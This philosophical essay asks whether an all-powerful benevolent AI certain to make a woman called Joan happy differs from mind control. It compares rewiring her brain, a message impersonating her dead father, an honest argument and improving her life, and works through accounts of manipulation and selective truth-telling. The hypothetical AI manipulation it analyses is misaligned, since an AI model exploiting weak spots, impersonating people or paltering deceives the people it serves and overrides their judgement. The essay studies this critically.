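# Is an all-powerful AI that is certain to make people happy morally different from mind control?

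## What is the argument that guaranteed help is mind control?

The argument that guaranteed help is mind control is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about a benevolent, all-powerful AI. If such an AI aims to make people happy and cannot fail, then nothing a person does can affect whether she ends up happy, and it is hard to say how the AI's help differs from taking over her mind. If the argument works, even the kindest all-powerful AI would wrong the people it helped. Otherwise, some feature must separate help from control, and people who think there is one tend to disagree about what it is. The puzzle is rooted in older debates about manipulation, free will and paternalism, which is interference with a person's choices for that person's own good and without consent. The argument has no well-known original source, though several writers on AI have come close to making it.

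### The AI and its aim

An all-powerful AI can bring about any possible outcome, so it never has to use a worse method because a better one is unavailable. A doctor could justify sedating a distressed patient by saying she had no cure to offer, but this AI has no such excuse. It still can't bring about a contradiction, so if making a person choose freely is contradictory, the AI can't do it.

The AI is also benevolent, meaning it aims at people's happiness for their sake. That excludes a company that keeps its users cheerful so they go on paying, and a ruler who keeps people contented so they don't revolt. This stipulation removes much of what people dislike about manipulators. *CCC/Code 8.7* (2021), a workshop report on using AI against modern slavery, counts manipulation by an AI system as undesirable when it puts the user in more danger, or when it serves the system's provider at the user's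 expense. A benevolent AI that never errs would do neither, so its manipulation would not be undesirable by that test.

The thought experiment assumes that bad luck, stubbornness and miscalculation never stop the AI from succeeding. This is a far stronger assumption than great intelligence, because an agent cannot control what it cannot predict, as a commenter pointed out in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Another commenter replied that it is hard to know in advance how well a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would predict chaotic systems. Assuming perfect success sets this dispute aside. The idealised AI is useful for finding out what people object to in control, but it is a poor forecast of any machine.

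Finally, the AI aims at happiness. It does not aim at giving people what they ask for, or at keeping them free, except where doing so would make them happier. This assumption is less simple than it looks, because "happiness" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it. Four meanings matter here:

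- Pleasure: a happy person has more pleasant experience than unpleasant.
- Satisfaction with life: she approves of her life as a whole.
- Getting what one wants: her desires come true, whether or not she feels anything when they do.
- Living well: her life contains things that are good for her whatever her attitude to them, such as the full use of her abilities.

### Mind control and its neighbours

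Mind control here means determining what another person believes, wants, feels or decides, in place of that person's own judgement. The nearest term in academic philosophy is "global manipulation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses it for the radical reprogramming of all or most of someone's mental states, through means such as brain engineering, supernatural intervention or brainwashing. Philosophers of free will invented such cases, and most of them think the victim has lost her free will.

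Ordinary manipulation includes guilt trips, flattery, nagging and playing up a fear. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) describes it as a way of influencing behaviour that is distinct from both coercion and rational persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes. Some say that manipulators bypass a person's reason, others that they trick her, and others that they put her under pressure. Persuasion is easier to define. It means offering a person reasons and leaving her to weigh them.

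Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgement and values. Mind control removes autonomy, while persuasion leaves it intact because the person still judges for herself what to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people have explored whether ordinary manipulation does on a small scale what global manipulation does wholesale. The argument about the AI raises the related question of whether help becomes mind control once it is good enough.

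### Four ways to make Joan happy

Suppose a woman called Joan is ill and poor, and her happiness is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The AI will raise it to 8 and can do so in four ways, each certain to work.

In the rewiring case, the AI alters her brain while she sleeps. The illness and the unpaid bills are still there in the morning, and she feels fine about them.

In the tailored message case, the AI sends her words chosen to exploit her weak spots. It knows that she is lonely, dreads being a burden, and believes almost anything from anyone who sounds like her late father. It writes to her in his voice, and she cheers up.

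In the honest argument case, the AI gives Joan a sound and honest argument that it knows will persuade her. Perhaps she has spent years measuring her life against her sister's, and the argument is that the comparison was never fair. Joan checks each step, finds no fault and agrees.

In the better world case, the AI cures the illness and ends the poverty. It sends no message and leaves Joan's brain alone, apart from whatever the cure requires. She becomes happier for the reasons anyone would.

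Most people would probably say that the rewiring is mind control and the better world is help, and would disagree about the two cases in the middle. The argument could undermine this ordering, because Joan ends at 8 in every case and could not have ended anywhere else.

The ten-point scale is convenient but can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness points out that when people rate their satisfaction with life, it may be arbitrary whether they say four or seven. Someone might reasonably be satisfied with a two, or only with a nine. The same person may feel highly satisfied with her life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being wrong either time. If only the number mattered, the AI could raise Joan's score by controlling which events she is invited to. So "8" has to mean being happy in whatever sense turns out to matter, not the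 rating Joan would give herself.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Joan will be happy whatever she does.
2. So her choices make no difference to whether she is happy.
3. Happiness is at least partly a state of mind.
4. To settle someone's state of mind whatever they choose is to control their mind.
5. So the AI's help is mind control, however gentle.

Premise 1 defines the AI's certainty as Joan ending up happy whatever she does. If she sulks, moves abroad or smashes the computer, the AI adjusts its own actions so that she still ends up happy. An AI might also be certain of success because it foresaw the single choice Joan was going to make, but that would be a weaker kind of certainty, and premise 1 would not follow from it. The argument's force comes from the words "however gentle" in line 5. Lines 1 to 4 don't mention brains, lies or pressure, so if the reasoning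 is good, it applies to the honest argument and the better world as fully as to the rewiring.

Nothing about right and wrong follows yet. To reach "and equally wrong", the argument needs a moral premise:

6. What makes mind control wrong is the settling of another person's mind, and no method, motive or result makes it any less wrong.
7. So guaranteed help is as wrong as any other mind control.

Premise 6 has to be this strong because a milder premise, that mind control is generally wrong, would show only that Joan has some complaint against the AI. A woman might also have some complaint against a stranger who shoves her out of the path of a bus, even if the shove was justified.

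### Whether she is happy, and how

Line 2 follows from line 1, but it is a weaker claim than it seems. Let *c* be any choice open to Joan and *H(c)* be how happy she ends up after making it. Premise 1 fixes *H(c)* at 8 for every *c*, but it leaves open how the rest of her life depends on *c*. Joan may retrain as a nurse or keep bees on the coast, marry or stay single, lose or gain a religious faith. These are large differences, and as far as the argument goes, they are up to her.

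Joan does lose a reason people often have for choosing one course over another, which is that they expect it to make them happier. She can still keep bees because she likes bees, or become a nurse because the town needs nurses. How serious the loss is depends on how much a person's decisions rest on her own future happiness, and people surely differ in this.

The number of choices left open doesn't account for ordinary judgments about the four cases, though. In the rewiring case, the AI might set Joan's mood and leave every decision about work, love and religion to her. In the honest argument case, it might change her mind about something central and so redirect her whole life. If control were a matter of how much of her life the AI determined, the rewiring could count as less controlling than the argument. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the objection to rewiring must rest on something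 else.

### The painkiller that never fails

Premise 4 is harder to defend. Suppose Joan takes a painkiller that never fails, and her headache stays gone for the afternoon whatever she does. The pill has settled one of her states of mind whatever she chooses, but it plainly isn't mind control, so premise 4 is false as it stands.

A defender of the argument can reply that Joan chose the pill and could have refused it. The reply has force, because she could avoid the pill's effect by refusing it but could not avoid the AI's effect that way. Refusing help is one of the things Joan might do, and by premise 1 she would end up happy anyway. If refusing could keep her at 4, the AI could fail, and we have assumed that it never does.

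Anyone who gives this reply, however, concedes that settling a person's state of mind isn't mind control unless it happens without their consent. Even settling it without consent doesn't always seem to be mind control. A nurse might add a painkiller to an unconscious patient's drip without asking anyone. People may call this good care, or paternalism if they know that he would have objected, but they wouldn't say that the nurse had controlled his mind.

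The last clause of the definition gives a better explanation. Mind control settles what a person believes, wants, feels or decides *so that her own judgement no longer does*. Joan's judgement never determined whether her head hurt, so the pill took nothing over from it. Premise 4 leaves this clause out, and so treats settling a person's feelings as the same thing as settling her beliefs, desires and decisions.

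How much this helps the AI depends on whether happiness resembles a headache, and here the meanings of happiness come apart.

If happiness is pleasure, guaranteeing it is fairly similar to relieving someone's pain for an afternoon, although a lifetime of guaranteed pleasure is a much bigger intervention. Moods affect what people notice and what they want. Sadness can be the first sign that a job or a marriage is going badly, and a woman who could never feel it might stay in both for decades, much as someone who could not feel pain might leave her hand on a hot stove. An AI that changed only Joan's feelings, but did so permanently, would eventually affect her decisions too.

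If happiness is satisfaction with life, the painkiller is a poor comparison, because satisfaction is a judgement. To guarantee Joan's happiness, the AI must guarantee that she judges her life to be satisfying. It can write that judgement into her head, or it can improve her life until she reaches it herself. In the second case she still uses her own judgement, but the AI will keep changing the facts until she is satisfied. A defender of the argument will say that her judgement is then only an obstacle for the AI to overcome.

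If happiness is getting what one wants, the AI can make a person happy by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants. Only the second method alters her mind. Premise 3 then becomes doubtful, because a person's wish can come true without her knowing it.

If happiness means living well, the last of these meanings, an AI might have to control Joan's decisions to guarantee it. Some accounts of living well, including Aristotle's, hold that it consists in acting well, so the AI could not guarantee that Joan lives well without guaranteeing how she acts. That is much closer to mind control than anything the pleasure view requires. The result is odd because living well lies partly outside the mind, which ought to make guaranteeing it less like mind control.

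So premise 4 holds for some kinds of happiness and some ways of producing it, but the argument works only if the premise holds for all of them.

### From "control" to "equally wrong"

The moral premise also has a problem. The phrase "mind control" is horrifying because of cases like rewiring. Line 5 extends the phrase to an AI that cures an illness, and premise 6 depends on the assumption that this is horrifying too. Accounts of manipulation face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation warns that if we define it as every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and then call it absolutely wrong, we have to condemn every influence on people except rational persuasion. The wide definition and the strict prohibition can each be defended separately, but few people would accept the result of combining them.

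Someone can therefore accept line 5 and reject premise 6. Curing Joan's illness and ending her poverty is fine, so if it is also mind control, then some mind control is fine and premise 6 is false. Those who think that only happiness counts would deny premise 6 even for the rewiring. The familiar debate on paternalism is partly about when, if ever, it is right to influence people's choices for their own good, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises this question again for AI systems that can mimic human empathy and speech. Lines 5 and 6 imply that it is never right for an AI that never fails, which is a strong conclusion to draw from five short lines and a stipulation.

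### Close relatives in print

The reasoning in lines 1 and 2 closely resembles that of *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2022 with the label "confused". The poster describes two pictures of a world with a superintelligence whose goals suit humanity. In the first, the AI understands and predicts people better than they do themselves and can bring about any outcome it wants, so their choices are "predetermined" and their control is an illusion. The AI's builders could still give it the goal of preserving the experience of free will. It would then keep putting people in situations where they had to deliberate, though the choice and its outcome would be in some sense fake. In the second, the builders limit the AI's power, or insulate human decision-making from it, so that people really do stay in charge.

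Unlike Joan's case, the question is about control of the world rather than control of a mind. The poster also draws no moral conclusion and wrote in the comments that the first picture wasn't meant to sound bad. But the central idea in both is that human choice makes no difference if an AI has enough foresight and power.

One commenter replied by imagining an AI that has a preference about everything, down to whether he sips his water at 10:04:22 or three seconds later, and arranges the inputs to his decisions to match. He called this a total loss of control, though not necessarily a loss of agency, presumably because he would still be the one deciding to drink. The distinction is useful for Joan, who in the honest argument case deliberates as much as she ever did. Another commenter proposed an AI that could manipulate people but doesn't want to, like a genie that grants a wish in the spirit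 in which the person made it. The poster was not satisfied, and asked what leaving people in control could even mean if the AI is clever enough to get them, without any coercion, to ask for a universe full of paperclips. A third commenter asked why anyone would want to control an AI that shares our values. A fourth was unbothered, saying that somebody else already makes the big decisions and the AI would at least make good ones.

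On a blunter version of the argument, which requires only prediction and no guarantee, everything a good enough predictor tells you is manipulation. If I can foresee how you will react to each thing I might tell you, then in choosing what to tell you I have in effect chosen your reaction, even if I only say true things. The same applies to presentation, because you will react at least slightly differently to a slide show than to a page of plain text, and I can foresee the difference.

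As it stands, this argument would also count it as mind control when a father calls "lunch is ready", knowing that his son will come downstairs. But foreseeing an effect is different from choosing one's words to produce it, and a speaker who would have told the truth however the listener took it has not steered him. The AI in the thought experiment cannot use this defence, because it chooses whatever will make Joan happy, including its words. Staying silent would not avoid the problem, since for an AI that foresees everything, doing nothing is also a choice with a known result.

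Prediction is central to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 post by a researcher who wanted a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI's motives. He worries, much as in the rewiring case, that an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. An AI that also respected social norms might reach much the same outcome slowly, by shifting the norms. He reviewed the published proposals for separating good counsel from manipulation, found none that solved his problem, and now suspects that no usable definition exists. People's decisions and deepest desires have causes, he argues, and the better an AI can model those causes, the less sense it makes to ask whether a person is acting for herself or under the AI's influence.

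This gives the argument some support, but not enough. A boundary can exist, and the cases on either side of it can differ morally, even if nobody can define it precisely enough for an engineer. People can recognise a bald man without an exact definition of baldness. The researcher would answer that a machine optimising against a vague boundary will end up crossing it. That is a serious worry about building such a machine, but it is a separate question from whether curing Joan wrongs her.

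*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts something like line 5 but rejects the moral conclusion. The book describes an AI design that has to know every human well enough to predict how they would value any conceivable outcome, and calls the design extremely intrusive. It argues that if AI above the human level is inevitable, and will inevitably be intrusive and manipulative, then the best option is manipulation by an AI based on human values. It also notes that Bill Joy and Bill McKibben, two critics of advanced technology, want humanity to forgo AI altogether, and treats this as a matter on which honest people can disagree. Choosing the best manipulator makes sense if every option manipulates, but this leaves open whether an AI that could avoid manipulating Joan would have respected her more.

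Anyone who accepts the better world but rejects the rewiring has to find a relevant difference between them, or else explain why the guarantee makes both objectionable. The obvious candidate is the means, since the honest argument works through Joan's reasons and the rewiring bypasses them. The tailored message suggests that the strength of the influence could also matter, because Joan may be unable to resist words that fit her so exactly. The problem may instead be certainty, in which case an AI that occasionally failed would escape the objection. Illness, weather and luck also change people's moods without their consent, so people may object to the presence of a planner. Joan's own opinion should count for something too, given that she ends up happy and may well approve of how she got there. Or the problem may be the balance of power, because Joan has no say in which of the four methods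 the AI uses.

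## Does it matter whether the AI works through people's reasons or around them?

The most natural way to separate help from mind control is by method, and philosophers have compared methods of influence mainly by asking what manipulation is. Four of their answers are relevant to Joan's case: manipulators bypass reason, trick people into mistakes, hide what they are doing, or don't care whether people see any reasons. A fifth, that manipulators pressure people, matters less here because the AI never needs to nag or threaten her.

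### Four accounts of manipulation

The simplest account, that manipulation bypasses reason, leaves out nearly all everyday manipulation. It fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of subliminal advertising as people commonly (and probably wrongly) imagine it, where a message flashes past too fast to notice and you buy a Coke without having thought about it. But a woman who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal. On a broader account, any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, but then a man who dresses up for a first date is a manipulator, and so is a health department that prints pictures of diseased lungs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, takes a position between these two and treats manipulation as influence that compromises a person's reasoning. This still leaves open what counts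 as compromising it.

On the trickery account, manipulation involves a mistake. Robert Noggle proposed in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless suspicions. In 1996 Noggle used the manipulator's own standard, so it mattered whether the manipulator thought the belief false or the emotion misplaced. Others who favour the account say that the mistake has to be a real one. Nagging is a problem for both versions, since a father who buys his nagging daughter a phone to get some peace isn't wrong about anything. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to include choices that people make against their own better judgement, so that the father's mistake is giving in.

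Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They imagine that you love martinis but have good reason not to drink. One group of friends parades the finest martinis in front of you, and you give in. You chose badly, but the choice was yours because you knew what your friends were doing. Another group knows that you worry about your weight, and quietly posts true articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober, as you agree you should, but these friends manipulated you. Susser and colleagues therefore judge manipulation by whether you are aware of the influence, rather than by whether your choice is rational or the outcome is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often use a similar definition,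 influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a car salesman was manipulating a customer would depend on how alert the customer was. Susser and colleagues reply that open influence is coercion if the target can't resist it, and that otherwise she has merely acted on bad reasons. On this view, Zaire has a complaint only if she couldn't resist the advertisements, but she seems to have one even if she could.

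Klenk himself sees manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something, without caring whether his method shows her any reasons there may be for it. Roughly, he would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons. On this account, a benevolent AI could still manipulate people. Parents may care a great deal whether a child has good reason to do something, yet choose whatever method gets the child to do it. Designers of "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any (by putting salad at eye level, for example), may do the same. Klenk counts both as manipulators in such cases. He doesn't define manipulation as wrong, though, and suspects that it is often permissible with young children.

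### The accounts applied to Joan

| Case | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Careless influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewiring | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Tailored message | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest argument | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Better world | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Rewiring is the clearest case of mind control, yet it might not count as trickery. The trickery account concerns the quality of the states a person ends up in, and perfectly skilled rewiring could produce excellent ones. Suppose the AI rewires Joan so that she feels fine even though she is ill and in debt. If that is the wrong way to feel, the AI has induced a mistake. But a Stoic would say that calm is the right response to illness, and if the AI agrees, then by Noggle's 1996 standard it has not tricked her. Or suppose the AI alters her brain to install the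 belief that the comparison with her sister was never fair. That belief is true, so the AI has not induced a mistake.

Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, partly fits Joan's case. On his view, a manipulator may get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Joan's case is similar in that she would now hold a true belief for no reason. But Renzo also thinks that manipulators exploit a person's power to reason, and the AI didn't use Joan's when it rewired her while she slept. Rewiring may be something worse than manipulation.

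The tailored message bypasses Joan's reason if we take "bypass" loosely, but not if we take it strictly. She reads the words, understands them and draws a conclusion, so she does some reasoning. But she believes the message because it sounds like her father, and the sound of a voice is no evidence that she isn't a burden.

The honest argument counts as hidden influence only if Joan is unaware of the influence. If the AI tells her that it thinks the argument is right and expects it to make her happier, it conceals nothing important. If it plants the argument in a magazine at her dentist's, the case is like the articles about calories. The case is harder if the AI gives her the argument openly but doesn't mention why it chose it. Susser and colleagues don't think that an influencer must disclose every psychological mechanism. People rely on reasonable assumptions about why others are addressing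 them, and an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. Smokers assume that health officials put warnings on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. They would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials in the hope of turning smokers into drinkers. Joan probably assumes that the AI is telling her about her sister because it is true. If the AI is telling her because it will cheer her up, she might feel manipulated too.

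Whether the AI is careless in Klenk's sense also depends on why it chose the argument. The argument does show Joan reasons, but if the AI would have used any method to get her to 8 and happened to settle on a sound argument, it has still manipulated her. An AI that considers only methods that show her reasons has not manipulated her, even though it might send her exactly the same words.

The better world looks innocent, and Susser and colleagues have no objection to it if Joan knows what the AI is doing. They count openly changing someone's options as a form of persuasion, as when a manager offers her staff overtime pay. But Joan may not know the AI is responsible, and may instead credit a new drug and a legacy from a forgotten aunt. Susser and colleagues write that people ought to be able to assume they aren't living on the set of *The Truman Show*, the film about a man whose whole town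 is a television studio. If Joan doesn't know about the AI, her life is a little like his. The philosopher Claudia Mills, by contrast, reserves the word "manipulation" for certain changes to how a person sees her situation, not to the situation itself, so by her standard a secret benefactor isn't manipulating anyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Mills's distinction is sharp. When Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous, he changes the outside world, but he also tampers very directly with Othello's mind. Unlike the handkerchief, which works by misleading Othello, Joan's cure works by making her well. At most, it misleads her about who was responsible for it.

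On a literal reading of Klenk's definition, the better world is manipulation, because the AI aims to make Joan feel happy and need not care whether the cure reveals any reason to be happy. On this reading, a nurse who brings a patient a blanket so that he will feel warmer would also be manipulating him. The definition seems too wide, probably because Klenk had in mind methods that might reveal reasons a person already has, whereas a cure gives Joan a new reason to be happy.

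### Five truths out of a thousand

A rule against lying still leaves the AI a great deal of freedom when it changes Joan's mind by honest argument. Suppose it knows 1,000 true statements relevant to how Joan's life compares with her sister's, and she has time to hear five. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose the five, even ignoring their order. The AI can foresee what Joan would conclude from each set, so it picks five true statements that will lead her to conclude that the comparison was never fair.

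People often do this to each other. Psychologists call it "paltering", which means creating a misleading impression with true statements. *JANUS* (2026) tests language models for the same habit, drawing on that research and on findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret them. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark based on conversations, has a separate category for "selective withholding", in which a speaker deliberately leaves out details, such as embarrassing ones. Nothing the speaker says contradicts the facts, so sorting statements into truth and lies would miss it.

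The AI could answer that somebody has to choose what Joan hears, because nobody can say a thousand things at once and any five would push her one way or another. Defenders of nudging argue similarly that a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The crowding doesn't excuse that bump. Likewise, the AI can't justify every selection by pointing out that it had to select something.

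A better defence would be that the five truths are a fair sample, meaning that Joan would reach the same conclusion if she heard all 1,000 statements. Suppose the AI tells her that her sister inherited their grandmother's house, has never been seriously ill, and so on, but leaves out that her sister gave up a career to nurse their mother while Joan stayed away. If Joan would still think the comparison unfair after learning this and the other omitted statements, the five truths were a good summary. Otherwise, the AI was paltering.

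The test is useful, but it doesn't separate teaching from manipulation. A physics teacher gives her class Newton's laws and leaves out relativity. Her pupils conclude that the laws hold at any speed, which they would stop believing if they heard the rest. Her selection fails the test, though she isn't manipulating anyone. She would be delighted for them to learn relativity later, and she may well tell them that there is more to come. The articles about calories pass the test, because you would still conclude that you shouldn't drink tonight however much more you learned, but your friends still worked on you in secret.

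There may also be no single *C(T)*. If the order of arguments affects people's conclusions, Joan could hear the same 1,000 truths in two different orders and reach two different views of her sister. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.*, the 2026 post by a researcher looking for a definition of manipulation, considers a cleaner standard based on what a person would eventually figure out with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Influence is counsel if it pushes the person towards that conclusion and manipulation if it pushes them away. The researcher has some concerns about the idea and doesn't know how to train an AI to follow it, but an all-powerful AI could presumably work out what Joan would conclude under those conditions.

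Even so, the standard may give little guidance about happiness. How satisfied someone should be with their life is partly arbitrary, as the trouble with Joan's ten-point scale showed. If she could reflect forever and reasonably end up either content or discontented with the same life, an AI that tips her into contentment isn't pushing her towards or away from the right answer.

It may be more revealing to ask what the AI would have said if the truth had been different. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Suppose the comparison with Joan's sister had been fair. An honest friend would have kept quiet about it. An AI trying to get Joan to 8 by talking to her would have looked for another set of cheering truths, and with trillions of sets available, it would very probably have found one. If so, Joan's good mood never depended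 on whether she had anything to be cheerful about.

Wanting a result isn't the problem in itself. Teachers want one too, and the same researcher argues that an AI can't explain anything new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. But a good teacher wants her pupils to believe whatever is true, so she would try to teach them something different if the facts were different, whereas the AI wants Joan to be at 8 whatever the facts are.

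An all-powerful AI could avoid this difficulty by changing the facts. If an honest survey of Joan's life would depress her, the AI can improve her life until an honest survey would cheer her up, and only then talk to her. Her mood would then match her reasons. The AI can cure illness and clear debts, but it can't change the past to make it true that her sister stayed away too. It can, however, tell Joan the whole story about her sister and raise her happiness some other way, so it doesn't need to mislead her with selected truths.

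### Through the senses or straight to the brain

Several writers, including Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), distinguish indirect interventions, which reach the mind through the senses, as words do, from direct interventions such as drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain. People have some control over what they make of the words they hear, but much less over what a drug does to them. Bublitz and Merkel argue that the law should therefore protect people more strongly against direct interventions.

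Neil Levy takes the opposite view in *Neuroethics* (2007). According to his parity principle, changing the external things a person thinks with is, other things being equal, morally on a par with changing her brain. He draws on the theory that a person's mind can extend into her surroundings. Suppose Joan has a poor memory and relies on a notebook to remember what her doctors said. An AI that altered the notebook overnight would do much the same to her as one that altered her memory. Levy also offers a weaker version of the principle for readers who find the extended mind far-fetched. If our reasons for objecting to a change in the brain apply equally to a change outside it, we should object equally to both.

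The weaker version is hard to reject, and Joan's case supports it. Writing to her in her father's voice is an indirect intervention, yet it is among the worst of the four cases. The better world could involve a direct intervention. If Joan's illness is a brain tumour, curing it means altering her brain, which might lift her mood before she has thought about anything, but few people would call that mind control. Many ordinary worries about drugs and brain surgery, such as side effects and imprecise targeting, also disappear if the AI never makes a mistake.

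Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer offer a compromise in *Moral Enhancement* (2015), an article on improving people's moral behaviour by medical and other means. They think the difference between direct and indirect means matters only insofar as it matches a deeper difference between passive interventions, which simply happen to a person, and active ones, in which she takes part. They don't condemn all passive interventions, but they think these pose a greater danger to autonomy and identity. This distinction fits Joan's cases better than the boundary of the skull does. She sleeps through the rewiring and contributes nothing to the change in her outlook. She checks each step of the honest argument, so that change is partly her work. With the tailored message, she takes some part, but she would have believed anything in that voice. Removing a tumour is also passive, but Focquaert and Schermer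 could accept it with suitable safeguards.

### Initiation and conditioning

C. S. Lewis drew a different contrast in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a short book on education. He thought traditional teachers taught the young values they lived by themselves. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet to die for one's country believed it. Lewis feared that later generations would produce "conditioners", who would stand outside all traditional values and decide what values to create in other people. He compared the old kind of teacher to a grown bird teaching its young to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper, who shapes the birds for purposes they know nothing about.

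Lewis's contrast concerns how the influencer regards what it passes on, so it applies to speech as well as surgery. If the AI judges that the comparison with Joan's sister is unfair, and tells Joan so for that reason, it is treating her as a fellow judge of the question. If it regards the belief only as something good for her to have, it is closer to the poultry-keeper, even though it cares about her. Sincerity can't be enough, however. A fanatic who beats his creed into his children lives by it himself, and Lewis could condemn him only for his methods or for what he taught.

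Lewis relied on the content. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and held that people who abandoned it would have only their own impulses to guide them in shaping others. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, disputes this in *On the Abolition of Man* (2024). He argues that shaping the values of future people need not be tyrannical even if there is no Tao, because people who see human values as part of nature can still care about those values, including not brainwashing anyone. His argument seems right, at least against Lewis's stronger claims. Joan can object to the rewiring without first settling whether morality is objective. A separate worry is that the contrast between guiding and manipulating people might rest on a mistaken idea of free will.

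### Rules that depend on the means

Existing rules for AI also distinguish between methods of influence, though they differ on whether manipulation must do harm to be prohibited. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to avoid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, which would cover many ways of choosing five truths from a thousand. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. Neither company makes an exception for manipulation that leaves the user happier. Article 5 of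 the EU AI Act is narrower. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It therefore doesn't cover a tailored message that harms neither Joan nor anyone else.

### When a better method is always available

The EU's harm condition makes sense for a law, which has to leave ordinary advertising alone, but it would be hard to defend as an account of what is wrong with manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion article by Susser and colleagues, describes the challenge to people's autonomy as a deeper harm than damage to their economic interests. Renzo makes a similar point about manipulation for the victim's own good. If I manipulate you into reaching a goal of yours, I have made your happiness my end, but I haven't treated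 you as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

Some philosophers disagree. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves a person to make her own choice, and that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily refuse it, since courtship would be worse without any. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and is wrong only when it violates some other right. Gibert can easily condemn the rewiring, because Joan has a right not to be operated on in her sleep. It is less clear which right the tailored message would violate, unless people have a right not to receive messages from impostors.

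Perhaps manipulation counts against an action, but a good enough reason can outweigh it. Many people would let an interrogator manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would be better to get the answer without manipulation if the interrogator could. An all-powerful AI, unlike many human manipulators, always has a way to avoid manipulation. It could have cured Joan, paid her debts and told her so, and she would have been just as happy. Her happiness therefore can't justify whatever is wrong with rewiring or deceiving her.

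This is enough to reject premise 6, that no method makes mind control any less wrong. It doesn't show that every use of the honest argument is acceptable. Suppose an AI uses only open methods, gives Joan only sound reasons, and picks five truths that she would still find decisive after hearing the other 995. She has little to complain about on any of the four accounts of manipulation. But the AI still knew before it spoke that she would agree, and it would have said something else if she had been going to disagree.

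## Does it matter how strong the influence is?

Even an AI that openly gives Joan nothing but sound reasons might have too much power over her. People already judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. They accept a quiet conversation, distrust whipping up a crowd, and consider it brainwashing to keep someone awake for three weeks while repeating the same sentence. Similarly, some parents have nothing against lectures but dread sending their children to university because they expect them to come home with different values. A sufficiently persuasive AI would undermine this way of judging, because it might influence someone as much as a brainwasher does through a quiet conversation alone.

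But these methods differ in more than strength. Keeping people awake for weeks would be monstrous even if it changed only one mind in a hundred, because it is cruel and ruins the judgement they need to assess what they hear. To find out whether strength itself matters, we have to vary it while keeping the method the same.

### Three measures of strength

An influence can be strong because it makes a choice much more likely. It can also be strong because it changes the person a lot. Converting Joan to a new religion changes her more than converting her to a new toothpaste, no matter how likely each attempt was to succeed. Or it can be strong because it affects many of her decisions, as a strict upbringing does.

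An influence can be strong by one measure and weak by the others. If a neighbour tells Joan that her kitchen is on fire, the chance that she leaves the house in the next minute rises from almost zero to almost 100%. The warning affects one decision, and she is much the same person afterwards. A novel she read at sixteen might do the opposite, slightly affecting each of a thousand later choices.

Probability can't explain why people rank the four cases as they do. All four methods are certain to work, so each raises to 100% the chance that Joan ends up at 8. By that measure, curing her illness influences her happiness as strongly as rewiring her brain does.

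### From 30% to 100%

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Joan will retrain as a nurse, and the AI has foreseen that nursing would suit her. It writes to her in her father's voice, urging her to apply, and has three versions of the message to choose from. The mild one would raise the chance to 35%, the middle one to 60%, and the strongest to 100%.

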